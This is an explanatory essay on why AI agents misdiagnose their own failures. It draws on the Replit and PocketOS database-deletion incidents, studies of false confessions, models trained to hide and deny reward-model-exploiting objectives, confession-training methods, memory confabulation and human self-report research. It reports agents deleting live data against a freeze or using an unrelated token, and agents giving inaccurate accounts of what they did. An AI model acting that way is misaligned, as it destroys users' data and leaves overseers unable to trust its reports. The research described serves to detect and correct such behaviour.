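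A common explanation for why people make excuses is that they are protecting their self-esteem, which a model may have no need to do. A model may still have learned to make excuses from human writing, but its later training also rewards answers that users like, and an angry user may prefer an apology. The frontier models that misjudged a teenager's writing almost never blamed the text or the set-up. On that evidence, accepting too much blame is a greater risk for models than making excuses.

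### The prediction for agents

If agents respond to questions as people do, the way someone asks about a failure will change the agent's account of it. "Why did you ignore the instructions?" should produce more admissions of fault, including false ones, while "Were the instructions unclear?" should produce more excuses. The log is the same in both cases, so any difference between the accounts must come from the question or from chance.

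The crash experiment also suggests that false admissions should be most common when an agent has a poor record of what it did and is given false evidence. Fast typing left the students with a poor memory of their actions, much as compaction does to an agent. The witness supplied false evidence, as a mistaken user or a false line in a summary might. An agent with neither problem should be much less likely to admit to something it didn't do.

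An agent would count against the prediction if it named the same causes however people asked, or if it denied false accusations as reliably as it admitted true ones.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database.

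Lemkin was already unhappy with the agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had started calling it "Replie" the day before and made it write an apology email. When he found the data gone, he asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said yes and listed its offences. Three of them were already in Lemkin's question: the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze.

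Some of what the agent wrote is easy to check. A log would show the command that deleted the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. A count of the recovered data could confirm the agent's claim that it wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. According to Gizmodo, the agent also said it acted after seeing what looked like an empty database. If so, the log should contain a query that returned nothing.

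The agent could have written other sentences without knowing why the deletion happened. It wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and broken a freeze meant to prevent this kind of damage. Those statements may be true, but any model could have written them after reading the instructions and learning that the data was gone. The same goes for the 95 out of 100 the agent gave when Lemkin asked it to rate the catastrophe on a scale that nobody had defined.

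The agent also said that it had made an error of judgment and had "panicked instead of thinking". This is a claim about an inner cause, and nothing published about the incident confirms it. A log could at most show an empty result followed at once by a destructive command, which would fit something like panic but would fit equally well if the model had treated an empty database as safe to delete. The second explanation would call for a better check on whether a database is really empty, but it is hard to say what repair would address panic. Replit's repairs did not depend on which explanation was right. According to Fortune, the company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

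Lemkin could have checked the agent's most harmful statement. Ars Technica's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) recounts that the agent told him restoring the database was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin got the data back, and he told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

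Lemkin accused the agent of lying, but its false statements made the damage sound worse, and a lie to escape blame would normally make it sound smaller. The statement about rollback was an ordinary hallucination about a product's features. The statement about destroying every version was also a false confession, because the agent admitted to something it had not done. People make false confessions too. Catlin and colleagues describe Medell Banks, who confessed after days of interrogation to a crime against a baby. Doctors later established that the baby could not have existed.

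In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea, citing Lemkin's harsh treatment of the Replit agent. One practical reason to agree is that the agent may then continue working from text that describes it as panicky and destructive and may misstate what can be recovered.

### The PocketOS confession

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

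Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published the agent's explanation as a confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says only that he asked the agent why it did it, which sounds neutral, but he does not give his exact wording. The reply began with a profane order, in capital letters, never to guess. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* took this to be one of the agent's instructions. If so, the context had a scolding tone before anything went wrong.

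The confession divides into the same kinds of claim as the Replit agent's account:

| What the agent wrote, in substance | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It guessed, against an order never to guess | Instructions, plus an inner cause | The prompt can confirm the order but not the guessing |
| It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Inner cause | A log shows the command but not the assumption |
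| It did not verify anything or check whether other environments used the volume | Log | Any check would appear before the deletion |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | Log | Opening the documentation would leave a tool call |
| Its rules forbid destructive git commands that the user has not requested | Instructions | Crane says this is consistent with Cursor's prompt and his project's rules |
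| Deleting a volume is the most irreversible action possible | General knowledge | Railway later recovered the data |
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Log | His messages would show any such request |
| It chose to delete the volume to "fix" the credential problem | Log, plus an inner cause | A log can show the problem but not the purpose |
| It should have asked first or found a safer solution | Instructions and hindsight | Most reviews of such a failure would recommend this |
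| It violated every principle it was given | Instructions | The full list of instructions would settle it |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Inner cause | Nothing published confirms it |

The confession ends by repeating several of these claims as a list, which makes it longer without adding any evidence.

The checkable claims may well all be true, but the agent could have got them right by reading its context, as an outside investigator would. The assumption about staging is the most useful claim for preventing another deletion, and it is plausible because the agent was working in staging. A reasoning trace from before the deletion that stated the assumption would support the claim. Without such a trace, the claim may only be a guess, since a model would guess the same thing from the facts.

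The agent seems to have taken on too much blame in at least one place. The rule it quoted was about commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the deletion went through Railway's programming interface and did not involve git. The agent reasoned that the rule's purpose still covered the deletion, because deleting a volume was far worse than the rule's examples. That is a sensible reason to think the agent should have applied the rule, but it does not show that the rule played any part when the agent acted.

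The confession also leaves out the token's broad access and the lack of a deletion delay, two causes that a self-serving account would have put first. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account, and the process for creating it did not make the narrower options obvious. Until that week, a deletion through the interface took effect at once, while the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. With that delay, the deletion could have been undone, whatever the agent had assumed about staging.

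Crane did not make the same omission, since most of his article is about Railway's tokens and backups and Cursor's safety claims. But he also presents the confession as the agent speaking "on the record" and treats the purpose the agent gave as an established fact. Abdelwahab also treats it as fact, writing that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The authenticated command Railway received does not show why the agent sent it.

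Both agents overstated how permanent the damage was. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, but Railway told Live Science that it had recovered the data (*"I violated every principle I was given"*). In fairness to Crane's agent, Crane could not undo the deletion himself, and Railway could not at first tell him whether the data could be recovered.

These incidents fit the prediction about excessive blame, but they are weak evidence for it. They became famous partly because the agents' words were so dramatic. Nobody published the same agent's answer to a gentler question, and both agents had done the main thing they were accused of. A proper test would use a log in which another program deleted the folder. The experimenter would accuse the agent in some runs and ask a neutral question in others, and would vary whether the agent could read the log.

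### How often models confess falsely

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured false confessions to another kind of accusation. They asked three models about four habits that nobody had trained into them, with 40 questions per habit.

| Habit | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
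| Flattering apparent Anthropic researchers | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over rival models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Overall, Llama confessed falsely in 31 of 160 answers, compared with one for the older Qwen model and four for the newer one. So language models do not all confess falsely at a high rate. But these three models differ in capability and training, and three are too few to establish why their rates differ. The count also rests on the assumption that a model lacks any habit it was not trained to have, which is doubtful for invented citations because models produce them without special training.

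Llama's answers also depended on wording. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". It falsely confessed on three of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models did not confess on any.

Cooney and colleagues put some of the same questions to a version of Llama 3.3 that did have a hidden aim. Other researchers had trained it to exploit quirks in a reward model, which scores answers during training. Llama admitted to having a hidden objective but denied having been trained to exploit such quirks. It also falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world.

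These questions asked about general tendencies rather than a particular logged action. They also involved no anger or false evidence, so they most resemble the direct questioning in the human experiments. The rates could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of an accusation.

It is also hard to find out whether a model believes what it confesses, because lie detectors cannot yet reliably tell an agent's sincere mistake from a lie. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's internal activity or its probabilities for particular answers. When a prompt had told the models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for models trained to lie. A judge that read the reasoning trace scored 0.82 on those models, but the researchers had selected them partly because they stated their hidden beliefs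 in the trace.

### Training models to report their own misconduct

If accusation is a poor way to get the truth, developers could instead train models to report misconduct routinely. In 2025, OpenAI's Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a confession after each main answer, rewarding the confession's honesty separately from success at the task. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that this achieved low false-negative rates, meaning that the models seldom misbehaved without admitting it.

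Scoring the confession separately from the task removes an incentive to hide cheating. Suppose a model cheats to pass the tests in a coding task. If admitting this lowers its task score, training favours concealment. If a separate score depends only on whether the confession is accurate, the model gains by admitting the cheating and loses nothing on the task. A person who knows that an honest report will not affect their pay is in a similar position.

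Such a reward cannot make a model report an error it has no information about. If the PocketOS agent really did assume that its deletion would affect only staging, a confession written seconds later could have admitted an unrequested deletion. It would not have mentioned the live database unless the agent had first checked the result. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

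A low false-negative rate also does not measure how often a model confesses to things it has not done. A model that confessed after every task would have no false negatives. Interrogation researchers count true and false confessions separately for the same reason. Training can encourage false confessions if it includes only cases with something to admit.

Dietz and colleagues measured both kinds of error using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. They had the model do its task with the adapter off, then switched it on and asked the model to review what it had just done and finish with "pass" or "fail". Because the adapter was off during the task, training the adapter for honesty could not change how the model did the task.

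To make training examples, a second model wrote tasks and paired each with two instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. For example, a request for feedback on an essay might come with an instruction not to upset the user. The second model was given the target model's responses to both instructions and wrote the reviews. Dietz and colleagues then filtered the examples, because a model trained to admit faults it did not commit would learn false patterns. The full collection had 28,321 examples from six models and covered 11 topics, including flattery and made-up statistics.

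They tested the method on a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Half of the test responses exploited a quirk and half were clean.

| Reviewer | Faulty responses it reported | Clean responses it wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 0% |
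| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The model itself, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The first row is evidence that a question's framing can't always draw out a confession. Some prompts told the model that it was under investigation for "critical alignment violations", but it still admitted nothing because it had been trained to deny wrongdoing. Neither the Replit agent nor the PocketOS agent is known to have had such training, so their readiness to confess is weak evidence of how a model trained to conceal would respond.

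The third row shows that training can reverse the denial without causing many false confessions. But one other version of the adapter, which caught just as many faulty responses, also reported 22% of the clean ones. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and give the result for the best of two to four prompts, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the training works.

The comparison with an ordinary Llama resembles the observer test, but the ordinary Llama was at a disadvantage because it had neither learned about the invented quirks nor had the review training. The model under test had learned the quirks during training, so it could have recognised one just by reading its own answer, and it might have recognised the same quirk in an answer it hadn't written. The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% is therefore good evidence that the model could report hidden knowledge, but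 it does not show that the model remembered anything about writing that particular response.

Another comparison in the same study makes memory a less likely explanation. In some versions, Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on only after the response, so the review could draw on the same internal values the model had computed while answering. In the others, the adapter was also on while the model reread the response, which altered those values. If the reviews depended on a faithful trace of the original computation, the first arrangement should have worked better, but its two versions averaged 84.8% and 87.3% accuracy, while both versions of the second averaged 96.0%. The first arrangement also gave the adapter less opportunity to learn what to look for, which could explain its lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues could separate memory from recognition by asking the trained model to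 review responses that another model had written to exploit the same quirks.

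## Diagnosing a failure, and what follows when a wrong diagnosis is stored

An agent that gives the wrong reason for deleting a folder may mislead the researcher once. If it also saves that reason as a lesson, it will read the lesson before later tasks, when nobody may be there to question it. Many agents now keep such notes. Studies of people suggest that accepting a false account can change what someone later chooses and remembers.

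### How a false account lasts in people

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then had them choose again from the same pairs of faces, without any swaps. People picked the face they had originally chosen 93.3% of the time after ordinary trials, 56.6% after swapped trials, and 43.8% after swaps they had not noticed. So after an unnoticed swap, more than half of the second choices went to the face the person had originally rejected.

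People had also spent longer looking at the swapped face, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. So in a second experiment, some participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they hadn't chosen it. They kept to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had been misled. This suggests that the false belief caused the change in preference, though each group had only 20 people and the difference was barely significant.

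False accounts can change memories as well as preferences. In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) showed 180 students a slideshow of a theft and asked ten questions about it, to be answered on 15-point scales. The students then reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had moved by four points. When they answered again, their memories had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was larger among students who believed they were reading another participant's answers. Cochran had expected this, since people can catch an error in their own report but have nothing to compare a stranger's report with.

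The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* describes a later experiment in which people identified a thief in a line-up and then had to justify picking someone they hadn't picked. Only 13% of those who noticed the switch later changed their identification, compared with over half of those who didn't notice. Noticing may not fully explain the difference, because people who remember the thief clearly are more likely both to notice a switch and to keep to their answer.

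If agents are like people in this respect, an agent that saves a wrong diagnosis will act on it in later attempts, even when it can read facts that contradict it. It would count against this prediction if agents performed as well with a wrong diagnosis as with none, or dropped a diagnosis after acting on it had failed.

### Learning from written lessons

*Reflexion* (2023) introduced a simple way for an agent to learn from failure without any change to the model itself:

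1. The agent attempts a task and fails.
2. It writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
3. The software stores the reflection and resets the task.
4. The agent reads its stored reflections and tries again.

The method improved results by 22% in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and by 11% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It still works with newer models. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested it with three open models on three sets of tasks. It did better than a plain agent in all nine combinations, though in one the gain was negligible. The lessons agents write must therefore be useful on average. But the agent has to diagnose its own failure, often knowing only that it failed.

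Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for cases where an agent kept a wrong diagnosis. They call this memory confabulation, meaning false beliefs that an agent writes into its memory and acts on across attempts despite contrary evidence. To count cases in ALFWorld, they used a narrower test and treated a reflection as confabulated if it didn't mention the task's object, such as the mug when the task is to put a cool mug in the coffee machine.

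They also measured how often an agent repeats itself. For a memory *M* containing the reflections *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

RRR = (number of reflections after *r*₀ that nearly copy an earlier one) / (|*M*| − 1),

where |*M*| is the number of reflections, and one reflection nearly copies another if a text-matching program scores their similarity at 0.85 or more. Suppose an agent writes five reflections. The second is new, the third and fourth repeat it almost word for word, and the fifth is new again. Two of the four reflections after the first are near-copies, so the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen when its rate reaches 0.5.

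They applied both measures to existing Reflexion logs, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each ALFWorld task. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 tasks, and its memory was frozen in 16 of them. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen memories named the right object. In the task with the mug, the agent wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task before every attempt.

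### Removing the memory, or repairing it

The agent's memory might have frozen only because the tasks were hard, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, whereas with its memory it had needed seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and they conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model regardless of what it remembered. The direct evidence that false reflections did harm therefore comes from two tasks.

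Even that evidence needs replicating. Dixit and colleagues list the original run as taking between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 14 of the tasks were beyond the model. The score of 0 out of 121 is also strikingly low. They identified the correct object for each task from its file name, so if the files didn't match the old logs, the score would be close to zero even for sensible reflections. A mismatch would explain both oddities, though the article doesn't establish that there was one.

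The repair reduces how much the agent has to diagnose for itself. A small program searches the log for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. It adds these to the request for a reflection, with an instruction not to invent other interpretations. With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. Part of the improvement in naming may be trivial, because the new request also restates the task, including the object.

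One of the three tasks better illustrates what the extracted signals can do. In its first attempts, the agent followed a search route from a different room layout. Once the request included the exact action that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and finished the task. Neither wiping its memory nor asking it to quote the failed step had been enough.

GPT-4o mini, a later model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help. But it solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its average repetition rate was still 0.53. It also made a new error by including text from its numbered plans in its actions, which the simulation then rejected. So the most dramatic error in *Honest Lying* occurs mainly in an old model, but naming the right object doesn't mean an agent has found out why it failed.

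Dixit and colleagues attribute frozen memories to feedback that consists only of "pass" or "fail". In logs from a simulated online shop with such feedback, 82% of the memories they examined were frozen, compared with 17% for the programming problems, where tests show which check failed. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the shop, 56% of the reflections in frozen memories described what had gone wrong, such as clicking on the wrong item, without explaining why. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a similar mistake by an agent playing a board game. The agent correctly noted in its reflection that it had run out of legal moves, but it did not identify the earlier choices responsible and kept getting into the same position.

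### Lessons from bad luck

Sometimes an agent's decision isn't the cause of its failure. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) used 256 invented tasks to test what 11 recent models learn from such failures. Each task offered two tools and a log of hundreds of past runs, in which one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent chose the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool for the next run.

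Averaged over the 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note instead. Both groups knew about the failure and could see that the better tool was still better, so the lesson outweighed evidence in the same context. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

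Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, nothing in the log showed whether failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken. Most of the effect came from these tasks. When failures were logged as one-off events, the effect was only about 4 percentage points. Lessons from the opposite case, in which the worse tool succeeded by luck, had almost no effect.

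The wording of the request for a lesson also affected which tool the model chose. The standard request asked for different things after a success and after a failure, and the failure version implied that something needed fixing, much as an accusing question does. When Nakayashiki used one neutral request for both and let the model say that nothing needed to change, choices of the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Adding a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time produced a smaller reduction, to 7.5%.

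### How a wrong lesson survives

If an agent concludes that a method never works, it may stop trying the method and so never find out that it was wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory, and notes that it grows the longer an agent runs.

Deleting the lesson may not be enough. Suppose the agent on the shared drive wrongly concludes that it should never open files in folders whose names start with "tmp". It avoids these folders in its next ten tasks, and the logs record this. When it later summarises the logs, it may write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found links between old and new lessons that fit the idea, but do not prove that the old lessons caused the new ones.

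There is firmer evidence about the effects of storage. In one set of experiments, agents wrote guidance for the task at hand, which was then either discarded or stored for later tasks. Storing it lowered the success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The agents whose guidance was discarded still kept their logs and could write new guidance from them. These results pool good and bad lessons, so they don't show how much harm came from wrong diagnoses. A correct lesson can also do harm when an agent applies it too widely. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons often helped on similar tasks but hurt on tasks just outside their proper scope. It proposes treating each lesson as a hypothesis and testing it on both kinds of task before saving it.

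### Finding the responsible step in a log

Better diagnoses would reduce the problem at its source. Researchers have tested how well models diagnose failures using a task called failure attribution, in which a model is given the log of another agent's failed run and asked which step was responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test of failure diagnosis, built from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. It defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. Suppose the agent on the shared drive trusted an out-of-date note at step 5 and deleted the folder at step 12. Correcting either step would have saved the data, so the decisive error is the one at step 5.

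Three experts labelled the logs by hand, which took more than 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion. The best methods in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. In the longest logs, accuracy on the exact step fell to almost zero.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised these scores by having a model work out how information moved through the run before assigning blame. The model first maps which steps used results from earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and judges which correction would have saved the run. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method correctly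 identified step 16 as the cause of the failure.

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods using three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log and answer | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% | 68.3–71.7% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

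A newer model that just reads the log is therefore hardly better at finding the exact step than the best methods of 2025. It usually gets close, but this is less impressive than it looks because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer.

The scores on Who&When Pro are higher partly because its failures are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This gives much better evidence that the labelled step caused the failure than an expert's reading does. But inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step in at least 95% of runs. In one of those systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56%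 to 59%. These models didn't seem to rely on the traces, but models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels did.

In a different test, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty step in 54.5% of 55 unstaged failures. About half is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the methods and models tested so far find the first faulty step in such failures. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026.

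Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labeled each of 486 natural failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding tasks averaging 120 steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores models against several experts' views, on the grounds that responsibility is often ambiguous.

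Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns logs into reusable instructions. Agents scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher on new tasks with these instructions than with instructions based on the system's own diagnoses. This result complements the findings about wrong lessons by showing that better diagnoses improved later attempts.

### Reading evidence and reporting on oneself

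A model that finds the faulty step in another agent's log is only reading evidence, and a person can check its answer. An agent can diagnose its own failure the same way. Its answer becomes a self-report only when it claims something the log doesn't show, such as that it had assumed the folder was a copy.

An agent may even be at a disadvantage when diagnosing a failure from a log it wrote itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to judge an action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models correct an error that comes from a user but miss the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of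 the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% across 14 open models, so the models could recognise the errors but usually didn't check for them.

Someone who wants a diagnosis should therefore give the log to a fresh session to examine, and not just ask the agent at the end of its failed run. The fresh session can miss things too, and it needs a log that the agent could not have altered.

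Even a perfect reading of the log may identify the faulty step without showing what led the agent to take it. Xu and Gao's results suggest that the reasoning an agent writes before acting can help. When they removed this reasoning from the logs, the accuracy of the three models reading them fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. But an instruction inserted at the faulty step caused the errors in those logs, so the mistake may have been easier to see in the reasoning there than it would be in an ordinary failure.

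## What recording reasons beforehand does for human accounts

Xu and Gao's results are a reason to routinely ask agents for notes before they act. People make similar records when they answer questionnaires, forecast events or file research plans, and psychologists have compared these records with what the same people said later. Writing something down does little for the writer's memory and helps mainly when somebody later reads the record.

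### Opinions that people think they always held

People who write an essay against their own view, and feel that they were free to refuse, tend to move towards the view they argued for. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell used this effect in an experiment published in 1970. They measured participants' opinions a week before the essay, then afterwards asked for both their current opinion and the one they had given the week before. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the control group recalled their old opinions accurately. The essay writers' opinions had moved substantially, but they said that their old opinion was the same as their new one, so Bem and McConnell could detect the change only by checking the first questionnaire.

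George Goethals and Richard Reckman found a stronger effect in 1973. They asked high-school students about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued for the other side. Afterward, most of the students who had supported busing opposed it. When asked for their original opinion, they recalled having opposed busing, and recalled stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said the discussion had changed their mind.

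The researchers had told these students that they still had the first questionnaire and would check it, but knowing this did not correct anyone's memory.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the same effect more finely. They chose 128 students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and 7 to 11 weeks later gave each an article arguing one side. On a nine-point scale, 1 meant the most extreme form of the student's own view and 5 meant unsure. Students whose article contradicted them moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled having started at 3.58, so they were aware of only about a quarter of their change. A second experiment, with 117 students, gave almost the same result.

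The article probably didn't cause all of this change, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Even students who read an article they agreed with went from 2.06 to 2.48. But students who read an opposing article changed much more, and their memories of their old belief shifted in the same direction. Those who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old belief.

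The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people infer their past opinions from their present ones, using a theory about how likely they are to have changed. They usually assume they haven't. This is Nisbett and Wilson's idea of a plausible guess, applied to memory.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) retested the essay method in many laboratories. People who argued against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but feeling free to refuse made no difference to the size of the change. That casts doubt on the usual explanation of why Bem and McConnell's participants changed their minds. It matters less for the finding about what they recalled, since the busing and spanking studies changed people's minds in other ways and found the same kind of error.

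### Forecasts that drift towards the outcome

An agent explaining a failure has information about the outcome that it lacked when it acted. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied how such information affects people's memory of their own expectations. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which outcomes they thought had happened.

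For outcomes that students believed had happened, the typical recalled probability was roughly

54 + 0.37 × the original probability (in %),

and for outcomes they believed had not happened it was roughly

7 + 0.63 × the original probability.

A student who had given an outcome a 20% chance would therefore tend to remember giving it about 61% if it happened and about 20% if it didn't. This drift towards what happened appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

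Psychologists now call this hindsight bias. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, credits this experiment and a 1975 one with starting research on it. The bias makes it harder to learn from surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was caught unprepared, and now remembers having given it 50%. This person may decide to prepare better for events with even odds, when the real lesson is to prepare for events that seem fairly unlikely.

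Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that stating a forecast protects a person's memory of it. The students who wrote forecasts before the trips showed much the same bias as 64 others who made none and afterwards estimated what they would have said. The comparison is rough, because it used other people's forecasts as a stand-in for the ones this second group never made. The forum post *Hindsight bias* gives the usual advice to write predictions down in advance. In this experiment, the written forecasts were useful to the experimenters, who could look at the sheets, but apparently didn't help the students, who had to recall their forecasts from memory.

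### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

A forecast records what someone expected but not how they arrived at it. To capture their reasoning, psychologists ask people to think aloud while they work. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report the information they are attending to at the moment, and that saying it aloud need not disturb the task. This works best if the thought is already in words. A mental picture has to be put into words first, which takes time.

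Problems begin when the experimenter asks for something the person would not otherwise have attended to. Ericsson and Simon include motives and reasons here, because for many activities people may not have them available at all. Someone who has to give a reason anyway must infer one. On this account, what is asked matters as well as when, and a person asked "why?" beforehand may guess just as they would afterwards.

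Ericsson and Simon also explain what makes a later report believable. Suppose people solve a puzzle and the experimenter asks whether they used intermediate goals. A "yes" is poor evidence, because they could say it without remembering anything. If they immediately name particular goals that suit the puzzle and fit other evidence of how they solved it, it is hard to see how they could have answered except from memory. People asked how they generally do such tasks are likely to give a summary, which may contain more theory than recollection.

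Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested reports given during and after a task. They had 24 students solve anagrams, complete visual patterns, add three three-digit numbers in their heads and choose the better of two gambles. Some worked in silence, some thought aloud, and others worked in silence and then reported their thoughts immediately after each problem, so they had only seconds to forget them.

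Students who could see only their own answer still forgot a good deal of their thinking. In all four tasks, they reported fewer thoughts than students who thought aloud, from 25% fewer in addition to 74% fewer in the visual patterns. In the addition task, reports of early steps fell the most, by 82%, compared with 30% for the final steps.

Students who saw the original problem again could reconstruct a method for solving it, whether or not they had used that method. After addition problems, they reported 13.3 thoughts on average, compared with 10.1 from students who thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that students invented some of these thoughts, since anyone looking at a sum can describe how to add it. The evidence is indirect because there is no complete record of what the students thought, and those who thought aloud may have left some thoughts out. An agent that rereads a task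 before explaining how it approached it could also reconstruct a method it didn't use.

Thinking aloud also changed performance, raising accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowering it on addition by 14. Ericsson and Simon's theory gave some reason to expect an effect on addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but not on the gambles. It also implied a risk for the visual patterns, where thinking aloud had no significant effect. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell in advance when thinking aloud will affect performance, and should always include a silent group for comparison.

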